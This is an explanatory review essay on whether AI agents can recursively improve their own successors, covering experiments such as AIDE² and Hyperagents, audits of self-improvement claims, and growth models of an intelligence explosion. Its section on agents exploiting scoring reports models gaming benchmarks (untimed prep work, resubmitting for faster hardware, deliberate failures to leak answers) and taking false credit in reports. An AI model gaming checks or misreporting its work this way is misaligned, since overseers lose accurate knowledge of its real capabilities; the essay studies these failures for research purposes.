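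Both agents also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.5 similarly stopped early on PostTrainBench, where the organisers had to tell it to continue each time. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the table experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, the agent made the opposite mistake and spent all $3,000 in just over two days. It used a better dataset, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new.

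Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers, which might have made them harder to please. Some members of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Newer models may also do better, since Opus 5 got considerably further than Opus 4.8 in Prime Intellect's study.

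AI systems have had more success with blind reviewers. In 2025, a workshop's reviewers scored one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 above the acceptance threshold. But blind review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and publicise only the successes. The shadow evaluations avoid both problems but cover very few cases.

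### Why execution and invention come apart

An agent that is trying to speed up a program learns within minutes whether a change worked. It can try hundreds of changes and keep the good ones, so it can succeed even if it is only modestly good at predicting which will work. In an Anthropic project on automated safety research, agents worked under similar conditions, guided by an automatic score, and beat a human baseline. Reinforcement learning also favours this kind of work, because developers can most easily train models on tasks that a program can score.

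A new method often does badly at first, and the researcher has to decide whether the idea is wrong, the code is faulty or the test is too small. Suppose a method improves a score by one point, and scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of two points. An agent that compares one run of each method will see the new one do worse about 36% of the time. With eight runs of each, the chance falls to 16%, and with 32 to about 2%. If the agent tests three such improvements using one pair of runs for each, it will keep all three only about a quarter of the time.

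This kind of mistake appears in all three studies. Weaker models in Prime Intellect's contest dropped good techniques after one run, the CRUX agents rejected reasonable hypotheses within hours, and Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that was already known to work. In each case the agent had a good idea and could write the code to test it, but gave up on it too soon. Much of what agents lack is therefore skill at judging weak evidence, which makes "invention" a slightly misleading name for it. Prime Intellect's results show that this skill varies widely between models and that the best already have a good deal of it.

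Kirgis and colleagues disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame a failure of reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. The explanation matters for forecasts. If the problem is mainly careless testing, more computing power and stricter procedures should help, much as Prime Intellect's eight-run rule did. In the CRUX experiments, however, procedures alone achieved little. The researchers required a long period of exploration, but the agents cut it short. The researchers also asked Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold after seeing the failures of earlier trials, and it made sweeping changes based on single examples, which was one of the faults it was supposed to correct.

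More reasoning did help. In trial runs without the extra reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers so poor that the researchers did not send them for review.

Training a stronger successor may not require much invention. Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the human record by combining known techniques, and nobody knows how much of the progress in leading models comes from such combinations. An agent that could reliably find, test and combine small improvements might train a better model without having an original idea. But it would depend on a supply of known techniques, which until now has come mostly from people.

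### A smaller model is not a superior one

Sol worked on Luna, which is weaker than Sol at AI research. OpenAI combines several tests of AI research into one index, on which Sol scores 57.9% and Luna scores 41.9%, about the same as the older GPT-5.5. If Luna then trained the next model, as in a series where each model builds its successor, it would be worse at the job than Sol.

An agent that trains a smaller model has advantages that it would lose when training a model stronger than itself. Because it is better at the tasks, it can write examples for the smaller model to imitate and check the smaller model's answers. A recipe that worked for the large model is a good starting point for a small one, and the run costs much less, so mistakes waste less money. Agents have most of these advantages in PostTrainBench and the nanoGPT speedrun, because the models they train there are tiny compared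 with them.

To train a successor stronger than itself, an agent needs a source of improvement other than its own answers. Reinforcement learning is one such source when a program can check the results, as in mathematics or software, because the model can then learn from its rare successes. Other sources are better data, a better design or more computing power. Agent A, in the earlier example, faced a harder test than any of the published ones because its successor had to outperform A itself.

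OpenAI's scores also give reason to doubt that a more capable model is always better at training models. Terra, the middle model of the GPT-5.6 family, is cheaper than Sol and scores lower on most general tests. Yet it scored slightly higher than Sol on the shortened PostTrainBench (51.5% against 50.3%) and higher on OpenAI's version of the nanoGPT task (14.5% against 9.69%). Chance may explain the differences, but if premise 4 were right, Sol should have scored higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of Sol, Terra and Luna reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

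## Whether improvement carries over to new tasks, larger systems and later generations

A higher score on one set of tasks helps a self-improving agent only if the improvement carries over to the next step of its work. For agent A's series to continue past B, this has to happen in three ways:

- From ordinary tasks to improvement work: as an agent gets better at programming or science, it also gets better at improving its base system.
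- From small models to full-size ones: changes that help in A's cheap tests still help in the six-week training run.
- From one generation to the next: B finds more improvements than A would have found from the same starting point.

Any one of these three kinds of carryover can fail while the other two succeed. For example, A might be very good at improving small models but build a successor, B, that is no better than A, because none of A's discoveries works at full size.

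### A test for each kind of transfer

Researchers can test the first kind by measuring how much agents with different scores on ordinary tasks improve a system. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper did something similar and found that a coding agent's own score only weakly predicted how well its descendants would do.

Testing the second kind means trying the same change on models of several sizes. Suppose two changes to the training code both save computing power:

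| Weights in the model | Saving from change P | Saving from change Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10% | 20% |
| 1 billion | 10% | 15% |
| 10 billion | 10% | 10% |
| 100 billion | 10% | 5% |

An agent that tests only the smallest model will choose Q, which is half as useful as P on the largest model. A second test at 1 billion weights would reveal the decline and use only a tiny fraction of the full run's compute, but the agent would have to guess how far the trend continues.

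The third kind needs the comparison from the example of A and B, in which the old and new improvers start from the same code with the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test. To show why the common starting point matters, they imagine two agents that both score zero, where any improver can raise the first agent's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If the old improver works on the first agent and the new one on the second, the new one looks eight times as good, although the improvers are equal. More results like these would not help, because each agent would still be paired with only one improver.

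Researchers more often use a fixed-improver control, running the whole process once with an improver that can change and once with the original improver throughout. The Darwin Gödel Machine was tested this way, against a run in which the starting agent made every edit. This control shows whether letting the improver change gives better results over a full run. But the improvers in the two runs soon have different agents to work on, so it does not show that a later improver would do better than an earlier one given the same agent.

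### AIDE²: better at research, but at improvement?

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe AIDE², a system that improves an agent's scaffold by testing it on AI research tasks instead of ordinary programming problems. In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measure of success, such as a model's accuracy, and improves the code within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the results and rewrites the first agent's scaffold. The inner agent sees one set of scores while it works, but its grade comes from data it never sees. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far.

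Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Some of the changes made the agent divide its effort among several approaches instead of always refining the current best. Others replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary. On some benchmarks this made prompts about 50 times shorter, which left more of the budget for experiments.

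The team then tested the agents on four benchmarks it had not used in the selection. Figures after ± are standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Final agent, step 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
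| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. It also beat the human-designed agent clearly on the programming contests and by a wide margin on weather forecasting, but its lead on the other two was no larger than the measurement error. The forecasting benchmark was a single task with three runs, but the result is still striking because none of the tasks used for selection resembled forecasting.

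AIDE² is therefore good evidence that research skill carries over to new research tasks. It is weaker evidence of recursion, because the human-designed agent made every rewrite. That agent also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model than the Gemini 3 Flash used by the agents it rewrote.

To find out whether an improved agent would also be better at improving agents, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They had the agent from step 47 and the human-designed agent each improve a copy of the step-47 agent over 50 steps, three times. The final grade averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-designed one. The step-47 agent reached its final level after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent after about 40, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because three runs are too few.

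The step-47 agent had beaten the human-designed agent on three of the four outside benchmarks and matched it on the fourth. If research skill carried over fully to improvement work, the step-47 agent should have done better here too. It did not, possibly because of a limit in the tasks or the model. The main run also ended at 0.778, so every improver may have been approaching the same ceiling, which would hide any difference between them.

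### Hyperagents: an improver that can rewrite itself

In AIDE² the improver never changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the improver inside the program that it edits. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which rewrites the code of both. The rest of the design follows the Darwin Gödel Machine, including its archive of earlier versions. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

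The researchers chose tasks in which skill at the job is plainly different from skill at editing code. In one, the agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. During the search the robot had to walk forward, and in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which requires jumping. These are the median test scores from five runs of 100 rounds:

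| Version of the system | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Improver can change | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver stays fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Improver can change, but no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The fixed-improver control did much worse on both tasks, so letting the improver change helped a great deal here. The hand-adapted system came close to the hyperagents, and the difference is not statistically significant. Its researchers had in effect supplied what the hyperagents developed on their own.

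Starting scores of zero make the progress look larger than it was. On paper decisions, the starting agent scored zero because it did not give its answers in the required format, and some of the later gain came from learning to use that format.

Zhang and colleagues then moved the improved hyperagents to a new subject, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze each improver and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The improvers from the earlier runs gained 0.630, while the original improver gained nothing. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing, so doing well on the earlier tasks was not enough.

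The successful improvers had written tools to keep track of their work. One tool recorded the scores of every version and calculated whether they were rising. Another stored notes on what had gone wrong, such as a correction that had led the agent to accept 94% of papers. Such tools are useful in any subject, which is probably why they transferred.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng did not count this experiment as a swap test, because the task agent had moved to the new subject together with the improver. The better result might have come from a better starting point. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 includes an experiment that separates the two:

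| What moved to the new subject | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Improver only | 0.620 |
| Both parts | 0.630 |

In the comparison that tests the improver alone, both sides start from the same task agent and have the same number of rounds. The result is strong evidence that a system can improve its own improver, and that the improvement can carry over to a subject the system has never worked on.

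However, the original improver was easy to beat, since its only instruction was to modify any part of the code. The starting grader also scored zero because of its answer format, so a large gain was easy. When the researchers started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader, 200 rounds with a transferred improver raised its accuracy on the full benchmark only from 56.1% to 60.1%.

The advantage also shrank when the original improver had time to improve itself. After 200 rounds in which the improvers could keep changing, systems that began with a transferred hyperagent scored 0.640 and those that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown self-accelerating improvement.

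### From small experiments to full-size models

AIDE² and the hyperagents changed only scaffolds. An agent that trains its successor also has to know whether a method that works on small models will work on large ones, and there is much less evidence about this.

Anthropic had agents based on its Claude models work on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did by itself, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The measure of success was

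share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000. They proposed hypotheses, designed all the experiments and shared their findings with one another, while people chose the problem and the scoring method.

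The agents worked many more hours than the people did, so the figures are not an hour-for-hour comparison of skill. But $18,000 for 800 hours is about $22 an hour, which a laboratory would be willing to pay for such results. However, the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents may have found something that was true only of small models or specific to the way this experiment was scored. In either case, an agent in A's position would have used its full training run on a method that did not produce the expected improvement.

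Autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a more encouraging case. An agent edits a training script, trains a small model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model's score improves. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that reviews the field, about 20 of some 700 edits were kept. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by 11%, and they still helped on a model with twice as many layers. This is a small increase in scale, however, since leading models can have a thousand times as many weights as the ones in these experiments.

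Scaffold improvements seem to carry over to other models more easily than changes to training methods. The essay describes LIFE-HARNESS, whose developers studied thousands of failed attempts by agents and found that faulty reasoning was the least common cause. Most failures came from badly formed commands, outdated assumptions about other software, or a context full of old material. The developers improved the scaffold around a model with 4 billion weights, and the changes also helped seventeen other models. A fix to how an agent issues commands can help any model that issues them the same way, but a change to a training method may not carry over because its effect depends on how the network learns.

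### How luck passes for improvement

Transfer also depends on the test or model used to decide which changes to keep. Over repeated rounds, the agent accumulates the properties that score well. If these differ from what the developers want, scores can rise for many rounds while little of value carries over.

This can happen with an honest agent and a fair test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what a loop would do if none of its proposals were any good. Suppose each version's score is its true ability plus random noise, and the loop keeps a new version whenever it beats the best score so far. The second version scored has a 1/2 chance of setting a record, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. With 99 useless proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

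1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

On average, the winning score would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the starting agent's, even though no version was better than any other. In practice, all versions usually take the same test, so their errors are not fully independent and the numbers will differ.

AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposed changes, and it accepted two and four in two repeat runs. The number of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence that they helped. Results on outside benchmarks are stronger evidence, because a lucky score on one test does not make an agent better at another.

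Of the studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 24 report gains that transferred only partly or not at all, though in some of them this finding concerns a comparison system rather than the main one. A coding system called the Mendel Gödel Machine improved from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two benchmarks it had not used. In a system that reads electrocardiograms, the gains on outside tests shrank from 13.07 points in the first round to 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when scores fell on three of the seven tests.

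### Agents that exploit the scoring

A capable agent can also find ways to raise its score without doing the job better, and this can be hard to tell from real improvement. For example, Claude Fable 5 set a record in a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, in the shortest time on one chip. During the runs, the scoring program measured a 22.0% improvement on the previous record. After the researchers removed the gains that broke the spirit of the task and timed the best solution 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%.

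The genuine improvement came from shrinking the pictures early in training, a known technique that nobody had used in this contest. Fable also moved some preparation to an untimed stage, resubmitted identical programs hoping to get a faster machine, and added a 60-second pause to let the chip cool before the timed part.

Fable called the real speedups "genuine" and used other words for the tricks, so it could evidently tell them apart. It often turned to the tricks after it had declared the work finished and the program had prompted it to continue. In another run, Fable took credit in its final report for techniques already in the code it had received.

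Gains from a training recipe that depends on a cool chip and a lucky choice of machine would not carry over to a successor, because the recipe saves nothing in a run that lasts weeks on thousands of chips. An agent that also misreports where its gains came from would give its successor a false account of what works.

The Meta-Agent Challenge is closer to the work of self-improvement, because it gives AI systems a day to build a working agent from scratch. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that only 5 of the 39 configurations beat a human engineer's baseline. Results varied so much that the same instructions could produce a working agent on one attempt and a broken one on the next. One system could not solve its task honestly, so it built an agent that failed on purpose to make the error messages reveal the correct answers, which the system then submitted.

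The essay also reports that this behaviour is more common and subtler in stronger models. The CIFAR contest fits this pattern. All three models gamed the scoring, and Fable, the strongest, did so most persistently. If the pattern held in general, each generation would need a better judge than the last.

AIDE² is a counterexample. Srikanth and colleagues tested its agents on writing fast code for AI chips, a kind of task that had not guided the search. They counted a result as exploitation if the code looked at least slightly faster in an isolated test but crashed in real training or kept less than half its speedup there. The exploitation rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the human-designed agent.

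The study does not establish which rewrites caused the fall, but the private grades are a likely reason. A trick that raised only the visible score did not help an agent in the outer loop. One rewrite also added to every prompt a reminder that private data would decide the score. The outer agent once found a scoring program that crashed on all its test cases whenever one failed, and it repaired the fault instead of exploiting it.

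### Learning from its own output

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews research on model collapse, in which successive models lose variety and get worse when they train on text that they or their predecessors wrote.

Sampling explains part of this. If one example in a thousand concerns a rare subject, a model that writes 1,000 examples at random has a 37% chance of never covering it. When that happens, a successor trained only on those examples cannot learn the subject, and later generations cannot recover it because they have no other source. The review cites a finding that even a small share of model-written text in the training data can stop models from improving as the dataset grows.

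Training on filtered solutions can still work, because a program that checks answers adds information missing from the model's own text. Mixing in human-written data can preserve rare subjects. The danger is greatest when the model judges its own answers, because its mistakes then pass the filter. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe an experiment in which a model trained on its own judgements. The share of its answers that it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at 20%.

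Using a different judge for the final test does not always solve this. In the same experiment, models from other families accepted many of the wrong answers too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem as

measured gain = true gain + λ × (increase in the flaw that the first judge rewards),

where λ is the degree to which the final judge shares that flaw. Suppose the first judge likes long answers, and the agent has learned to earn 10 undeserved points by writing at length. If the final judge is half as susceptible, λ is 0.5 and the measured gain is 5 points too high. A test that runs a program or compares answers with a known solution usually has a λ near zero for flaws of this kind. Many research questions have no such test.

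### What the audit found missing

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's October 2026 audit of recursion claims, only 4 ran swap tests with equal budgets. Another 3 used the same starting point but did not report equal budgets, 7 ran a fixed-improver control, 9 made some other comparison and 3 made none. The new method came out ahead in 22 of the 23 studies with a comparison, but most of these results do not address the claim that the improver is better.

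Existing swap tests have mostly given favourable results. In the MetaRSI test, the original improver worked on one copy of a system and an updated improver worked on another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. The results for STOP were mixed, depending on the model.

The audit also found gaps in the testing of the 90 systems whose developers describe them as recursively self-improving:

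| Kind of evidence | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Final system tested on tasks that had no role in selection | 60% |
| Comparison with another method on an equal budget | 37% |
| At least two complete runs of the loop, each tested independently | 22% |
| Control with useless feedback or random acceptance | 19% |

The true share of these studies that used separate tasks for the final test may be somewhat lower. A language model first read the papers, and human readers then checked a random sample, in which only 45% of these studies had used separate tasks. Where the model and the human readers disagreed, a third reader sided with the human in 174 of 177 cases. The counts of improver comparisons are more reliable because a second reader coded them independently. The audit covers only public papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a similar one, so it leaves out private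 tests by AI companies.

There is even less evidence from robotics. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that none of the physical AI studies they reviewed had isolated a gain due to recursion. Repeated trials are expensive because robots wear out and someone often has to put the objects back after each attempt. The tests used to judge success can also fail. In one of the reviewed studies, a robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds, although changes to its skills kept passing their tests. The test for reaching an object used an imaginary sphere around it, and the agent had learned to pass by stopping exactly on the sphere's surface.

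Cost is a large part of the problem for software agents too. If the true difference between two improvers is as large as the usual variation between runs, researchers need about 16 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The AIDE² team had three runs of each, and a single run of 99 rewrites had taken eight days. Srikanth and colleagues say a conclusive test would have been too expensive. For an agent that trains full-size models, one run of the loop requires several complete training runs, so even a large company may be unable to run a swap test of the same quality.

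## Whether the gains keep coming: returns, computing power and bottlenecks

Even if each successor keeps every earlier improvement, progress slows when the difficulty of finding new improvements grows faster than the systems' ability to find them. Economists have a standard model for weighing these two effects, and researchers now apply it to AI that does its own research.

### A model of the feedback loop

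Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts with a simplified example. A company has enough hardware to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the next two doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each time.

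The general version is a growth equation from the economist Charles Jones (1995). Let S be software efficiency, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do, and let R be research effort. Then

(dS/dt)/S = a × R^λ × S^(−β).

The left side is the growth rate of S, and a is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

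When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling S doubles the number of AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is greater than β. This is equivalent to the returns to research, r = λ/β, being greater than 1, where r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table starts from an assumed first doubling time of one month.

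| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 100,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 33 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5.0 months | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 months | 7.8 months |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

If r stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would happen within about nine months. No real system could do that, so r must eventually fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a software explosion could raise efficiency 100,000-fold, or about 17 doublings. After that many doublings at r = 1.2, progress would be about seven times as fast as at the start.

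The value of r makes much less difference to the first few doublings. Even at r = 0.7, software would become 32 times as efficient in under ten months. Forethought therefore warns that a fizzle could still bring a year of very fast progress, when AI can already do all of its developers' research.

In the model, the workers are equally able and grow in number but not in intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this a "labour explosion" and describes it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

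Earlier writers had the same idea but did not give estimates. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff modelled AI researchers whose labour grew with the speed of their computers. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) described the problem in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as optimisation power (the skilled effort put into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to that effort). In Jones's equation, R^λ roughly corresponds to optimisation power and S^β to recalcitrance.

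### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so estimates of r come from research by people. If S and R both grow at steady rates, r equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of R. In Forethought's roughest estimate, the typical computer algorithm for large problems has improved by about 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States has grown by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4.

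Forethought gives more weight to image recognition, where Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning under constraints), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

These figures leave out gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds, and new abilities that do not show up as efficiency. Forethought estimated that each might raise r by up to a factor of two, and arrived at a best guess of 1 to 4. It then lowered this to 0.5 to 2, because researchers had made the past gains while their hardware was growing quickly. The adjustments rest mostly on judgement, and each is large enough to move r across the threshold of 1.

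*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares Tadepalli's own estimate with others, including those of Davidson and Houlden and of Ho and Whitfill. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of about 1.

| Estimate | What it measures | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
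| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI research as a whole | about 1 | – |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges excludes values below 1. Tadepalli's estimate is the most relevant to a population of AI models doing research, because the computing power needed to run each model determines how many the hardware can support. He estimates that the efficiency of running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories grows about 2.4-fold.

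The choice of data can change the estimate of r considerably. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs each triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when all software gains are counted, which would make r about 2.1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists further sources of error in estimates of r. Some improvements, such as the transformer design that language models use, save much more computing power in large models than in small ones. Growth in hardware may therefore have produced some of the gains that researchers attribute to better software, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore progress in fine-tuning and scaffolds, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by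 the number of people who publish papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

### How fast the acceleration would be

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how long full automation would take to speed up progress tenfold. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last (2^(1.01 − 1.40)). If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

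This result depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, whereas λ is at most 1 in the standard model. With the same r of about 1.39 and the same first doubling, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months at λ = 1 and 44 months at λ = 0.5. An r above 1 makes progress accelerate in the model, but the acceleration can be slow if researchers often duplicate one another's work.

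The equation is also unreliable for the sudden increase in labour when automation begins. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's daily work. Expert-level AI with similar running costs would therefore provide the labour of about 20 million researchers. If a company had 2,000 researchers before, its workforce would be 10,000 times as large, and the equation with λ = 1 implies that progress would immediately be 10,000 times as fast.

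Forethought expects far less, with the time for each doubling falling from about six months to one or two months. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested such models mainly on industries growing by a few percent a year. Some problems also have to be solved one after another, no matter how many researchers are available.

### Ideas get harder to find

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find, so a steady rate of improvement takes more and more effort. His main example is computer chips. Doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in recent years as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues cite similar evidence from agriculture and drug development.

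Supporters of the growth model accept this evidence, which is why the equation contains β. But r can stay above 1 even if the effort increases greatly, as long as the results increase even more. Forethought cites an estimate that r was about 7 for computer hardware, though it thinks this may be somewhat too high. Chips did not cause an explosion, because faster chips did not add chip designers the way better AI software would add AI researchers.

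Thorstad's objection is stronger against the assumption that r stays constant. Over 17 doublings, r could start at 1.4 and fall below 1 after five, and progress would then slow. Forethought agrees that r must reach zero at the physical limits of computing. It argues that these limits are probably well above human level, because people were just the first animals intelligent enough to do science, and current models need far more training than a brain does. These are reasons to expect room for improvement, but they don't show how quickly the remaining ideas become harder to find.

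### Whether thinking can replace experiments

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and measuring the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model. If hardware stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, each has less computing power for experiments.

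How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. Let L be research labour and E computing power for experiments, with both equal to 1 at the start. A standard formula for their combined output is

output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

If labour grows 100-fold while computing power stays the same, the formula gives these results:

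| σ | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 (the inputs work only in fixed proportions) | none |
| 0.5 | 1.98-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 30-fold |

If σ is below 1, extra thinking can raise output only up to a limit. At σ = 0.5, for example, output can at most double.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite results from two economic models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so progress could accelerate on fixed hardware. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, and σ is close to zero.

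The second model gives a pessimistic result because, in it, better software does not increase the number of useful experiments. Suppose a company has enough hardware for ten experiments at a tenth of full size. If training becomes ten times as efficient, it could run 100 experiments of the old kind. But its next model will also be ten times as large in effect, so an experiment at a tenth of full size takes as much hardware as before, and the company can still run only ten.

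Forethought replies that researchers can often learn enough from much smaller runs. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Large numbers of AI systems doing research could also check experiments for errors before running them, stop unpromising ones early, and concentrate on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompts and scaffolds. However, past researchers may have found easy gains each time larger hardware became available, and those gains would end if the hardware stopped growing.

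The evidence from agents is mixed too. Karpathy's changes from small-scale experiments still helped on a model with twice as many layers, but the method that Anthropic's agents found did not transfer cleanly to production models. The more often such failures happen, the more full-size experiments an improver needs, and the more realistic the pessimistic model becomes.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, call the existing estimates inconclusive and propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a great deal, the inputs are strong complements.

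### Training every generation anew

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company can use a new model only after training it. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more. If each generation needs such a run, a company can complete at most four generations a year, even if its AI researchers think of improvements in minutes.

Forethought answers that more efficient training can also make the runs shorter. If efficiency improves 30-fold between generations, a company could cut the training time to a third and still train the new model with ten times as much effective computing power. After a two-month run, the next three would take 20 days, about a week and about two days. However many runs there were, they would take no more than 90 days in total. Companies could also improve a model by fine-tuning it or changing its scaffold, without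 repeating the whole run.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers it very unlikely that the time per generation can keep shrinking towards zero, as infinite growth would require, because long computations have to run and new models need testing. Growth could still be extremely fast. Even if a generation could never take less than a month, doubling efficiency every month would raise it 4,096-fold in a year. The paper considers the most plausible sequence to be an acceleration as the generations get shorter, then steady growth at a new, much higher rate, and finally a slowdown as the systems approach some limit.

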